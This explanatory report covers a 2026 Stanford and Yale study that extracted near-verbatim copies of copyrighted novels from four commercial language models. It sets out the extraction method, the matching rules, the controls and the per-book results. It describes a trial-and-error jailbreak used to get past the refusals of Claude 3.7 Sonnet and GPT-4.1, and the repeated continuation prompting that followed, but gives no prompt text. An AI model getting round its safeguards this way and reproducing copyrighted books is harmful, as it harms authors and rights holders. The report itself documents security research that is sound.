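# The Stanford and Yale study that extracted near-verbatim books from commercial language models

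## What did the study report, and what does a reader need to know first?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained on enormous collections of text, including published books. In January 2026, four researchers at Stanford and Yale reported in *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) that they had extracted some of those books from commercial models. They tested four models from 2025. Their main result is the share of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* that each model output almost word for word: 95.8% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% for xAI's Grok 3 and 4.0% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

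These percentages measure "near-verbatim recall", the share of a book's words that appear in the output, in order, within near-exact passages of at least 100 matched words. This excludes scattered phrases and short coincidental matches. A low score can still represent a lot of text. GPT-4.1's 4.0%, for example, is roughly 3,200 words, all from the first chapter.

The researchers gave each model only a short opening passage from the book (the seed), asked it to continue, and then kept asking. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after a jailbreak, a way of prompting that bypasses a model's safeguards. The team tried thirteen books and extracted four of them nearly whole from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

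### How a language model produces text

A language model is a very large mathematical function. What it computes depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) gives a simple example of a firm that wants to predict its sales from its advertising budget. The firm might start by guessing that sales equal 2 times the budget plus 5,000, then compare the guess with past records and adjust the two numbers until the formula is 50 times the budget plus 7,500. Those two numbers are the model's weights, and adjusting them is training. A modern language model has billions of weights, which start out as random numbers, and it is trained on text instead of sales records.

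Because a function takes numbers as input, software first splits the text into words, parts of words and punctuation marks, called tokens, each with its own number. A token is about three quarters of an English word on average.

During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a text. The Copyright Office uses the example of a passage from *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England". Given the words "There are few", the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The training software measures the probability given to "people", the word Jane Austen wrote, and adjusts the weights slightly to raise it. It does the same for each later token in the passage, and then for a vast number of other passages. One of these may be a sentence by Lemony Snicket that begins "There are few sights", which leads the software to adjust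 the weights to make "sights" more likely instead.

Most of what the model learns in training is general. It picks up grammar, common facts and the habits of English prose because the passages have these in common. But it can also learn the exact continuation of a particular text. If anything, training encourages this, since the score depends on predicting the author's next token, and a long enough run of preceding words will usually fit only one book.

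A chatbot generates all its text one token at a time, using the same prediction. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024), an essay that explains memorization to lawyers, gives the example of "once upon a". A model trained on fairy tales will probably rank "time" as the most likely next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text so far, and feeds the longer text back into the model to predict the next one.

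It follows that the probability of getting one particular passage, with tokens t₁ to tₖ, after a prompt z is a product:

P(t₁, …, tₖ | z) = p(t₁ | z) × p(t₂ | z, t₁) × … × p(tₖ | z, t₁, …, tₖ₋₁)

Such a product shrinks very fast as the passage gets longer. Suppose the software draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, and the right token has a probability of one half at every step. A run of 50 tokens, or about 38 words, would then come out correctly about once in a quadrillion attempts. If that probability is 99% instead, the run comes out correctly about 60% of the time. If the software always takes the top-ranked token, the requirement is less strict, but the right token still has to rank first at nearly every step. General skill at English does not produce that kind of certainty over thousands of words of a novel, because a sentence can continue in too many other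 ways. Ahmed and colleagues therefore treat long near-exact output as evidence that the weights hold the text.

Some developers release a model's weights after training. Anyone can then download this open-weight model, examine it, and see the probabilities it assigns. Meta's Llama models are the best-known example. Other developers keep the weights private and sell access to a finished service. Outsiders can send prompts to such a production model and get text back, but they see little of what happens in between.

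A production model also runs inside a larger software system. Cooper and Grimmelmann distinguish the model from that system, which may include filters on users' inputs and the model's outputs. A chatbot that declines to recite a novel may therefore still have that novel in its weights. An earlier study, on which Cooper and Liang both worked, had recovered almost all of the first Harry Potter book from an open-weight model, Llama 3.1 70B. The new study tested whether the same could happen with production models, which nobody had settled and which developers had added safeguards partly to prevent.

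### Memorization, extraction and regurgitation

Arguments about copying by language models often go wrong because people use three different words as if they meant the same thing. Cooper and Grimmelmann define each one separately. A model has *memorized* a piece of training text when it is possible to reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece. Imitating Dickens's style doesn't count as memorization, because the imitation is not a near-exact copy. Reproducing "once upon a time" doesn't count either, because the phrase is far too short and belongs to no particular work.

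*Extraction* means deliberately prompting a model so that it outputs memorized text. *Regurgitation* means that a model outputs memorized text, whether or not the user wanted it.

Take the opening page of *A Tale of Two Cities*, and suppose that a model's weights encode it. The model has memorized the page, and this is true even while the model sits unused on a disk. A researcher who types in the first dozen words in order to get the rest, and gets it, has extracted the page. A student who asks for help with the first paragraph of a short story, and receives Dickens's paragraph instead, has run into regurgitation without looking for it. (The researcher's result is regurgitation too, but a wanted one.)

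Successful extraction shows that a model memorized the text, but the model may also have memorized text that the researchers failed to extract. GPT-4.1, for example, refused to continue at the end of the first chapter, but it produced more text from some books when the researchers restarted it from later chapters. Ahmed and colleagues therefore describe the percentages above as a loose lower bound on what the models had memorized. Because the researchers were deliberately trying to extract the books, the percentages also don't measure how often an ordinary user would encounter copied text.

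### The authors and the timetable

Ahmed Ahmed and A. Feder Cooper contributed equally to the paper, which they wrote with Sanmi Koyejo and Percy Liang. All four have positions at Stanford, and Cooper is also at Yale. Cooper is also an author of the essay from which the study takes its vocabulary.

According to the paper's disclosure statement, Ahmed had support from a Knight-Hennessy Fellowship, a National Science Foundation fellowship and a Georgetown Foundation grant. Cooper works for AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI, and was a full-time postdoctoral researcher at Microsoft until December 2025, so Cooper worked for Microsoft while the experiments ran. Microsoft is a defendant alongside OpenAI in the copyright suit that the New York Times brought in December 2023. The disclosure statement adds that nobody should attribute the results to Microsoft.

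The authors also thank Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, for comments on a draft. Lemley has represented Stability AI and Meta in copyright cases about AI, according to The Atlantic's *AI's Memorization Crisis* (2026). These ties seem unlikely to have produced this result, because Microsoft and Meta both have reason to prefer the opposite one.

The experiments ran from mid-August to mid-September 2025. The researchers kept the period short because companies change their production models over time, and they wanted to test all four models on the same books before that happened. On 9 September, shortly before testing ended, they told Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI what they had found. They then held the paper back for 90 days, until 9 December, to give the companies time to respond, as researchers who find a security flaw commonly do. The paper came out on Tuesday, 6 January 2026, going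 by an article in The Atlantic dated 9 January.

The study came out as a preprint, a paper that its authors post online before a journal or conference has reviewed it. There is no sign yet of a reviewed version. ML Anthology's list of Cooper's publications, *Cooper, A. Feder*, does not include the paper, but this is weak evidence because the newest entries are from a 2025 conference.

### How the press presented it

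Much of the coverage contrasted the study with what AI companies had told regulators. In 2023 OpenAI wrote to the Copyright Office that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from", and Google told the Office much the same.

In his Atlantic article, Alex Reisner quoted both statements and concluded that the study "proves" that the models do contain such copies. None of the AI companies he named agreed to an interview. Two weeks later, Le Monde's *How researchers got AI to quote copyrighted books word for word* (2026) reached a similar conclusion. It began with Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books widely used in training, and some AI proponents' argument that models keep only fragments of what they train on. The Financial Times covered the study in February, and Ars Technica republished its article. The German technology site heise was more guarded,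 writing in *Autocomplete* that the research "casts doubt" on the companies' position.

Coverage of the study conveyed its general message more accurately than its numbers. The Decoder's *Researchers extract up to 96% of Harry Potter word-for-word* puts the highest of the four figures in its headline, followed by the phrase "leading AI models", which could lead a hurried reader to think that 96% was typical. The article itself is careful and repeats the researchers' warning against comparing the models. But according to the caption under one of its charts, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced nearly all of *A Game of Thrones*, while the same article reports a few lines later that GPT-4.1 scored zero on that book. Whoever wrote the caption seems to have misread the bars showing missing text as showing extracted text.

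The researchers claimed less than some of this coverage suggests. They conclude on their summary page that, even with safeguards, extraction of copyrighted training data "remains a risk for production LLMs". They do not rank the models. They adjusted the settings separately for each one, and most of the figures come from the single run that yielded the most text, so the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 95.8% and Grok 3's 70.3% is not evidence that Claude had memorized more. Except for the four books that Claude 3.7 Sonnet output nearly whole, they claim memorization only of the passages that appeared in the output. The study covered only thirteen books, most of them chosen because an earlier model had memorized them heavily, so it also cannot show how much models memorize in general.

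On the central technical point, though, the authors are not timid. They state flatly that all four models had memorized at least parts of the books and that the memorized text is in the weights. Here the distance between the paper and Reisner's article is mostly a matter of one word. "Copy" is a term of copyright law, and the paper leaves it to lawyers and judges to decide whether it applies to a model. (Cooper and Grimmelmann had argued in their essay that it does.)

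The study shows that four models had memorized parts of certain books. It does not support Reisner's broader claim, quoted by the law professor Matthew Sag in *The Fallacy of Compression*, that large language models "don't 'learn'—they copy", because a model can memorize some text and also learn a great deal. Sag calls the underlying idea, that training compresses texts into a model, "technically accurate but thoroughly misleading". Cooper and Grimmelmann insist that memorized text really is inside the model, but they also hold that much of what these models do is generalize from their training data.

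## How was the text drawn out, and what counted as copied?

The researchers couldn't inspect the four models' weights, so their claims about the weights depend on how little of each book they supplied and how strictly they compared the output with the original.

### The two phases

For each book and model, Ahmed and colleagues began with a test. They split a seed from the start of the book, usually its first sentence or two, into two parts. They gave the model the first part, asked it to continue with the original text, and kept the second part as an answer key.

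To score the test, the researchers found the longest unbroken run of words that the model's response shared with the answer key, and divided its length by the length of the answer key. A score of 0.6 or more was a pass, so if the answer key was 50 words long, the model had to produce at least 30 of them in a row. This is a loose standard, and the researchers don't treat a pass as evidence of extraction. They used the test to decide which books to pursue, because early trials had suggested that the second phase wouldn't work with a lower score.

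This was the phase in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 needed a jailbreak. It supplied no further text from the books.

In the second phase, the researchers repeatedly asked the model to continue, often hundreds of times. The model's earlier output stayed in its context, so each response continued from the last. A run ended when the model refused to continue, produced a phrase that marks the end of a book, such as "THE END", or had received a preset maximum number of requests. Server errors also cut some of the Grok 3 runs short. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, this phase took 480 requests with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 171 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 52 with Grok 3 and 31 with GPT-4.1. The researchers then joined the responses in order and compared the result with the book.

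The first part of the seed was the only text from the book that a model received in these runs. When a model output a passage from a novel's ninth chapter, its input contained no text from the book except a few words from the first page and whatever the model had already written. In early trials with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the researchers ended a run when the model output the book's actual last sentence. They later switched to general phrases like "THE END" so that nothing in the second phase relied on the book's text. Other runs restarted GPT-4.1 at later chapters, using each chapter's first sentence as a new seed, but the main results leave those runs out.

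### The thirteen books and the control

Eleven of the thirteen books are under copyright in the United States: *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire*, *1984*, *The Hobbit*, *The Catcher in the Rye*, *A Game of Thrones*, *Beloved*, *The Da Vinci Code*, *The Hunger Games*, *Catch-22* and *The Duchess War*. The other two, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, are in the public domain, so the researchers could publish full comparisons of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's output with the originals.

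Ahmed and colleagues chose most of these books using the results of a companion study, *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025), which tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books. Ahmed and colleagues could not see the production models' training data, so they used the books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized heavily as a stand-in for it.

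The researchers compared the models' output with the text of each book, which they took from Books3, a dataset from 2020. The four models' knowledge cutoffs (the dates when their training data ends) range from June 2024 for GPT-4.1 to January 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All thirteen books had therefore been in circulation for years before any of these models finished training.

One of the thirteen books, Courtney Milan's *The Duchess War*, failed the first phase with all four models, so the second-phase results cover only twelve. The models may still have trained on Milan's novel, because a model can train on a book without memorizing it. Meta trained its Llama models on Books3, but Cooper and colleagues could extract little or nothing from most of the Books3 titles they tried, apart from copyright notices.

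The researchers also tested a fourteenth book as a control, Gareth Brown's novel *The Society of Unknowable Objects*. It was published digitally on 31 July 2025, about two weeks before the experiments began and six months after the latest of the four models' training cutoffs. The models had almost certainly never trained on it, so a sound method should extract none of its text. The book failed the first phase, as the researchers had expected.

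That result is evidence against the worry that a model will produce the right next words for any novel if someone pushes it hard enough, but it comes from only one book. Because the control never reached the second phase, the researchers also had no long output from it to compare with the novel. The control therefore can't show whether their method might sometimes count new writing as copied. Answering that requires looking at the details of the count and at a much larger set of controls in the companion study.

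### How the researchers counted copied words

A model that reproduces a whole novel will almost never do so perfectly. It may drop a comma or write "wood fire" where the author wrote "wood-fire", and a test that required an exact match would then score the output at zero. A test that added up every matching phrase would count phrases like "he got up and went to the door", which could come from many novels. Near-verbatim recall is a compromise between these tests, though much closer to the strict one.

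The researchers first standardized quotation marks, dashes and ellipses in both texts, removed the underscores that mark italics in Books3 files, and put everything in lower case. They then split each text into words at the spaces. Other punctuation stayed attached to its word, so "house" and "house," counted as different words.

Software then found the longest exact run of words that appeared in both the book and the output, and repeated the search separately on the text before and after that run until nothing was left to match. This produced a list of matching blocks in the same order in both texts. No part of the book could belong to more than one block, so a passage that the model output three times counted once.

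The software then merged and filtered the blocks twice. Each time, it joined neighbouring blocks if the gap between them was small and about the same size in both texts, then threw away any block that was still too short.

| Round | Widest gap it can bridge | Largest difference between the gap in the book and the gap in the output | Shortest block it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 words | 1 word | 20 words |
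| Second | 10 words | 3 words | 100 words |

The third column is the alignment condition. The second round merges two blocks only if g₁ and g₂ are both at most 10 and |g₁ − g₂| is at most 3, where g₁ is the number of unmatched words between the blocks in the book and g₂ is the number between them in the output. If a model replaces one of the author's words with nine of its own, both gaps are short enough, but they differ by 8, so the blocks stay separate.

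The length of a merged block is the sum of the exact matches inside it. The words in the gaps add nothing. The matched words are the total length of all the blocks that survive the second round, and the score is:

near-verbatim recall = matched words / words in the book

Suppose a model's version of a passage matches the book in three exact blocks of 60, 45 and 30 words. The model has replaced one word with another between the first two blocks, and six words with six others between the last two. The first round joins the blocks of 60 and 45 words into a block of 105, because the gap between them is only one word. The six-word gap is too wide for this round, but the software keeps the 30-word block because it is longer than 20 words. The second round allows a six-word gap, so it joins the two remaining blocks into one of 135. This is over 100, so the passage adds 135 matched words. In a novel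 of 80,000 words, that would be a recall of about 0.17%.

Small changes to this example would greatly change the count. If the last block had been 15 words long, the first round would have removed it, and the passage would have counted as only 105 words. If the model had written ten words in the second gap where the book has six, the difference of four would have prevented the second merge, and the final filter would have removed the 30-word block. An isolated exact passage of 90 words does not count, although hardly anyone would attribute 90 consecutive matching words to coincidence.

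In the paper's example from *Frankenstein*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced a passage with small formatting differences that split it into six exact blocks, several of them very short. The researchers used two rounds because a single round with a 100-word minimum might have discarded the whole passage. The first round repaired the smallest breaks, and the second joined the remaining blocks into one of 141 words. Gemini 2.5 Pro's output for *The Da Vinci Code* also contained some exact matches, but they were short and scattered, and the filters removed all of them.

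### What the count misses

Even in the *Frankenstein* passage, which spans 150 words in the book, the measure left out nine words in the gaps between blocks. Ahmed and colleagues say that counting them would have been just as valid. They also note that the measure would have excluded the whole passage if any of the six blocks had been a little shorter.

The software can also miss copied text that is in the wrong order. If a model output chapter five of a novel before chapter four, the software could match only one of them to the book and would treat the other as new writing, even if it was copied word for word. Differences between editions can also prevent matches. The Books3 copy of the first Harry Potter book has British spellings such as "Mum", according to Cooper and colleagues. If a model had memorized an edition with "Mom", that word would not match wherever it appeared.

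Near-verbatim recall also excludes text that follows the book without repeating its words. For instance, GPT-4.1 continued the opening of *A Game of Thrones* with a fight in the snow between the same young knight and the same pale figures, mostly in new sentences. Copyright law may still be relevant to output like that.

The researchers tried several other gap widths and minimum lengths before choosing these rules. They concluded that looser rules would also have been reasonable, but chose the strictest ones that could still join a passage broken up by punctuation.

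In principle, the rules could also count a passage as copied when only one word in three was right. The first round sets no minimum length for the blocks it joins, so a long chain of single matching words, each separated from the next by two wrong words, could add up to 100 matched words. The researchers considered this kind of patchy match and tested a version of the measure that also checked whether the words in each gap resembled one another. The results did not change substantively, so this weakness does not seem to matter in practice.

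Recall is the share of the book that appears in the output, so it can be high even when most of the output doesn't match the book. For *The Hobbit*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced about 167,000 words, of which about 67,000 matched. The novel has about 95,000 words, so recall was 70%. The other 100,000 or so words of output were either different text or repeats of earlier output. Someone who didn't own the novel would have had trouble telling which parts were Tolkien's.

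The length of the reference file also matters, and it may explain an inconsistency in the paper. The headline figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* is 95.8%, but in the detailed results the researchers divide 76,001 matched words by a book length of 82,382, which gives 92.3%. They don't explain the difference. A likely reason is that the Books3 file ends with the first chapter of the second Harry Potter book, as Cooper and colleagues noticed when they used it. Subtracting about 3,000 words from the length would raise 92.3% to 95.8%. It would also account for the headline figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, but not for Grok 3's. The discrepancy is too small to affect the study's conclusions.

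### From output to training data

The four developers have not disclosed exactly what they trained their models on, so Ahmed and colleagues had to infer it from the output. A model can only memorize text that was in its training data, so anyone who claims to have extracted a passage is also claiming that the model trained on it.

The argument works by elimination. The extracted words did not come from the prompt, and general skill at English, or even knowledge of the plot, can't explain them. So they must have come from the model's weights, which could hold the passage only if it was in the training data.

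The weak point, if there is one, is the second step, which depends on how unlikely a model is to produce the right words of a book it has never seen. Cooper and colleagues could measure this because an open-weight model lets a researcher compute the probability of a given continuation without waiting for the model to generate it. They took four books published in 2025, including Gareth Brown's novel, and tested them on models released before then. For one, Emily Henry's *Great Big Beautiful Life*, they gave Llama 3.1 70B up to 800 tokens of the real text and computed the probability that its next 50 tokens would match the book exactly.

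The novel had about 62,000 such passages. Apart from the copyright notice, the model's highest probability of reproducing any of them was on the order of one in 10 quadrillion. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as memorized only if that probability is at least one in a thousand. Passages in this kind of research are usually 50 tokens long, well under half the length of the 100 matched words that Ahmed and colleagues required.

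The same experiment answers an objection from the economist Tyler Cowen, discussed by Cooper and colleagues, that the right prompt can get a model to output anything, so whoever wrote the prompt does the copying. Cowen compares a language model to a toothpick. If you measure a toothpick finely enough and convert its length into letters, you can find any message in it, including today's lead article in the *New York Times*. But 800 tokens of Henry's own prose were not enough to get Llama to produce the next 50. Prompting produced long unique passages only where the model had memorized them.

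These controls do not transfer perfectly to the commercial models. Nobody outside the companies can compute the same probabilities for Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Cooper and colleagues accept that larger models, which predict text better, might need a higher threshold. But chance would become a serious explanation only if a better model raised the probability of one in 10 quadrillion by an enormous factor. Choosing the best of several runs doesn't make chance plausible either. The researchers tried nine combinations of settings with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and nine attempts would raise a one-in-a-quadrillion chance to only about nine in a quadrillion.

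*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, a 2025 paper by Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, including Koyejo and Liang, seems to challenge the argument more directly. The team trained a set of small models from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of web text and collected 50-token passages that each model could complete exactly when given the first half. A model with 1.6 billion weights completed about 152,000 of these passages. The team then deleted every exact copy of the collected passages from the training data and trained new models on what remained. The new models still completed as many as 40% of the deleted passages.

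The surviving completions don't seem to undermine the inference. The team traced a random handful of them and in every case found near-duplicates that the filter had missed because of some small difference. They also tried a much stricter filter, which removed any stretch of training text that shared even five consecutive tokens with one of the passages. The new model could then complete only about 1% of the passages, and many of those were predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. The team found no case in which a model had produced a distinctive piece of writing on its own.

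The experiment used small models completing about 19 words at a time, so it can't settle what a far larger model might do. But it supports a qualified version of the inference. If a model completes a long and distinctive passage, it trained on that passage or something very close to it, though not necessarily an exact copy. Ahmed and colleagues likewise say that the text they extracted was in the training data "near-verbatim".

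### Could the text have come from quotations?

All but a few of the thirteen books are among the most quoted novels in English. Fans post favourite passages, students copy paragraphs into essays, and public websites host whole pirated copies. A model could learn much of *Harry Potter* from these sources even if its developer had never used a file of the book.

Part of this objection is right. Cooper and colleagues tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model not trained on whole copyrighted books, and found that it had still memorized some passages from such books. In Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, these included two quotations, a verse from the King James Bible and part of Barack Obama's speech to the 2004 Democratic convention. Phi 4 had also memorized some passages of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, each of which the team found on at least three different web pages.

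A match with a book does not, by itself, prove that a model trained on that book. The clearest example is *Careless People*, Sarah Wynn-Williams's memoir of working at Facebook. It came out in March 2025, yet older Llama models could complete several passages in it. One was the epigraph, which comes from *The Great Gatsby*. Others were statements by Mark Zuckerberg that newspapers had reprinted many times. The models had memorized those words from other sources.

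Quotations scattered across the web could explain the study's short matches, but they are a less likely explanation for the long ones. GPT-4.1's total for *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire* was 105 matched words, which a single quotation on a fan site would account for. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's longest near-exact passage from the first Harry Potter book is 9,070 words long, and people rarely quote that much. Scattered quotations could produce such a result only if the excerpts on the web covered the text almost without a break and the model had learned to put them in order.

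Liu and colleagues tested whether models can do this kind of assembly. They took a text too recent for the models to have seen, an excerpt of about 250 tokens from a *New York Times* article on the sprinter Noah Lyles, and cut it into overlapping chunks. They surrounded each chunk with random tokens and gave models as many as 2,000 of these examples as extra training. With chunks of 25 tokens, the models mostly failed to produce the full excerpt. With chunks of 100 tokens, only some of them managed it. (Other ways of disguising the text worked much better, such as replacing some of its tokens at random. But in those cases each example still ran through the text from beginning to end.)

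This is only suggestive. The models had at most nine billion weights, and larger ones did better, so a big production model might do better still. Real quotations also come surrounded by sensible text instead of random tokens, which probably makes them easier to learn from. But the excerpt was only about a page long, and the researchers had made sure that the chunks covered all of it. Nobody has arranged the internet's quotations from *1984* to provide that kind of coverage. For the long passages, a copy of the whole book, or at least of whole chapters, is a much more likely source.

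The main conclusion would hold even if the model had learned every word from quotations, because that objection concerns only where the text came from. The quotations would themselves have been training data, and the model's weights would still contain J.K. Rowling's sentences, in the right order, for anyone who could extract them.

The study provides little evidence of where the text came from, because a model's output can't show whether its developer used Books3, another pirate library, a scanned paperback or a fan's website. Even for the Llama models, which were certainly trained on Books3, Cooper and colleagues do not claim to know which copy of a passage the model learned from.

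## How much of each book came out of each model?

Ahmed and colleagues reported 45 runs that reached the second phase, covering twelve of the thirteen books. The four models wrote just over two million words in those runs, of which about 664,000 counted as copied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced about 482,000 of the copied words.

The table gives near-verbatim recall for every run, calculated from the paper's word counts. All the runs took place in August and September 2025.

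| Book | Words in the book | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Great Gatsby* | 48,177 | 97.5% | 9.4% | 14.8% | not run |
| *1984* | 100,024 | 95.5% | 5.9% | 9.6% | 3.6% |
| *Frankenstein* | 69,704 | 94.3% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 82,382 | 92.3% | 74.0% | 69.0% | 3.9% |
| *The Hobbit* | 95,343 | 70.2% | 5.2% | 7.2% | 2.0% |
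| *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire* | 198,267 | 35.6% | 0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 99,964 | 32.6% | 1.0% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| *The Catcher in the Rye* | 73,566 | 10.1% | 1.0% | 3.5% | 0.7% |
| *A Game of Thrones* | 292,416 | 5.6% | 0.1% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| *Beloved* | 97,759 | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0% | 0.1% |
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 139,537 | 0.8% | 0% | 0% | not run |
| *Catch-22* | 174,344 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0% | not run |

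GPT-4.1 failed the first phase for *The Da Vinci Code* and *Catch-22*. It passed it for *The Great Gatsby*, but the main results don't include a second phase for that book.

Most runs recovered very little of the book. Median recall was 2.0%, and 18 of the 45 runs were below 1%. Only seven runs recovered more than half of a book, and five of those were with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The other two were with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, both on the first *Harry Potter* novel. That novel accounted for three quarters of all the text extracted from Gemini 2.5 Pro and nearly two thirds of the text extracted from Grok 3. On every other book, recall was below 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and below 15% for Grok 3.

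Even the nearly complete books are not exact copies. By the study's strict count, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's *1984* lacks about 4,500 of the novel's 100,000 words. Its *The Great Gatsby* has the highest recall in the study but also contains about 5,200 words that the count did not match to the novel. Many of these repeat passages that the model had already output.

### Figures that do not agree

The table's percentages for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* are lower than those reported in the news. The paper's word counts give 92.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (95.8% in the news), 74.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro (76.8%), 69.0% for Grok 3 (70.3%) and 3.9% for GPT-4.1 (4.0%).

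The extra chapter in the Books3 file could explain three of these gaps, but Grok 3 would then score 71.7%, above its headline figure. The researchers' project page, dated January 2026, gives the four headline figures and does not mention the difference.

The discrepancy affects Ahmed and colleagues' claim that Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered over 94% of four books. Based on the word counts, it recovered that much of only three, and *Harry Potter* was slightly below 94%.

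The paper also gives two results for GPT-4.1 on *A Game of Thrones*. According to the main text, the model copied nothing from the book, but the detailed results list 226 matched words. That is a tiny part of a 292,000-word novel, but it would mean at least one copied passage rather than none.

### What the runs took

The next table compares the four runs on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

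| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak attempts | 258 | none | none | 5,179 |
| Cost of the second phase | $119.97 | $2.44 | $8.16 | $1.37 |
| Longest copied passage, in words | 6,658 | 9,070 | 6,337 | 821 |

The jailbreak works by trial and error, and the researchers allowed up to 10,000 attempts for each book. The table shows how many attempts it took to reach the best first-phase score, so an earlier attempt may already have passed.

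GPT-4.1 usually resisted for many more attempts than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It took 1,405 attempts on *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire* and 7,842 on *A Game of Thrones*, compared with six on each for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But the two models took almost the same number on *The Hobbit*, at 24 and 23, and GPT-4.1 took slightly fewer on *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, the two books in the public domain.

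Claude 3.7 Sonnet was expensive mainly because it had to process everything it had written so far each time the researchers asked it to continue. During the *Harry Potter* run it processed about 29 million input tokens, nearly 250 for every token it wrote. The input grows roughly with the square of the book's length, so a book twice as long costs about four times as much. Anthropic also added a charge for long contexts that the researchers could not find explained in its published prices.

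The most expensive Claude 3.7 Sonnet run, on *Beloved*, cost $189.20 but yielded only 1,957 matched words, while the run on *The Great Gatsby* extracted almost the whole book for $39.85. The model's twelve runs cost about $1,280 in total.

Extracting text from GPT-4.1 cost little because the model refused early, as The Decoder pointed out. The $1.37 figure is also an upper estimate. OpenAI's billing system was down when the researchers tried to check the cost, so they calculated it from the number of tokens. With a discount for repeated input, it would be about $0.83.

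The $2.44 cost for Gemini 2.5 Pro covers only the run used in the main results. The researchers had to find the right settings first, and all their runs of that model on the first Harry Potter book cost $171.26.

The cost figure for Grok 3 is harder to trust. The paper's cost table lists 24,474 output tokens for the *Harry Potter* run, or about 18,000 words, but its detailed results give the output as 72,078 words. The two numbers can't describe the same complete run, so the reported $8.16 cost and 52 requests may both be too low. Several other runs with Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have the same problem, and the researchers call their costs approximations.

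The longest passage in the study is the 9,070 words from Gemini 2.5 Pro, about a ninth of the novel, or some 30 pages of an ordinary paperback. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came close with other books, producing single passages of 8,835 words from *The Hobbit* and 8,732 from *Frankenstein*. Gemini 2.5 Pro's longest passages from those two books were only 571 and 448 words.

### Why the runs ended

When Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced a whole book, it often ended with "THE END", and the software stopped there. The runs on *Beloved*, *The Hunger Games* and *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire* instead continued until they reached the limit of 600 requests.

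That request limit also limited the possible score for *Goblet of Fire*. The novel has 198,267 words, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written 96,703 when the run ended, so even a perfect recitation would have scored only 49%. Its actual score was 35.6%, which means that 73% of what it wrote was copied. The researchers raised the limit to 1,000 requests for *The Hobbit* because copied text was still appearing. They didn't do the same for *Goblet of Fire*, so the effect of a longer run on its score is unknown.

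GPT-4.1's runs always ended in a refusal. Everything it copied in the main experiments came from first chapters, and on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* its last response before refusing was "That is the end of Chapter One." By then it had written 4,315 words, 3,182 of which matched the book. Until it refused, it copied at nearly the same rate as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did on *Goblet of Fire*.

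Grok 3 refused only once, on the 24th request for *1984*, when it offered to "continue the narrative in a way that respects the source material". Its *Harry Potter* run stopped without a refusal, before the output reached the length of the book. Server errors cut off some of Grok 3's runs, and the paper does not say whether this was one of them. If it was, the headline figure of 70.3% partly reflects a fault in xAI's service.

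It is also unclear why Gemini 2.5 Pro's run on that novel ended. The model sometimes returned empty responses, which counted towards its request limit, so the run may have reached the limit when more text could still have been extracted.

### What a low percentage can hide

*A Game of Thrones* is so long that the 1.3% extracted from Grok 3 comes to 3,749 words, about a dozen paperback pages. The 5.6% of the same book extracted from Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 16,501 words, more than twice as much text as the 14.8% of *The Great Gatsby* extracted from Grok 3. The 35.6% of *Goblet of Fire* is 70,660 words.

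A model could also score low either by stopping early or by departing from the book's text and continuing to write. Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered 5.2% of *The Hobbit*, but it wrote only 5,721 words in that run, and 86% of them were copied. Grok 3 wrote about 251,000 words in its run on *A Game of Thrones*, nearly the length of the novel, and only 1.5% of them were copied.

In most runs, the model reproduced at least part of the first chapter and then began writing its own text. Once that happens, it is hard for the model to return to the book, because it is continuing its own text instead of the author's. It may have memorized chapter twelve, but nothing in the conversation now prompts it to reproduce that chapter.

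The researchers used the runs that restarted GPT-4.1 at every chapter to check how much their method was missing. In these runs they also kept trying when the model refused, and it sometimes accepted a request it had previously rejected. To score these runs, they combined the copied passages from all the chapters of a book, counting each passage only once.

GPT-4.1 produced more text this way, so its low scores in the main table partly reflect where it refused, not only what it had memorized. The two sets of results are not equivalent, because the new runs gave the model more of each book to work from and took much more effort. The cost of running GPT-4.1 on *1984* rose from at most $0.62 for the main run to at most $21.71 for all the runs together.

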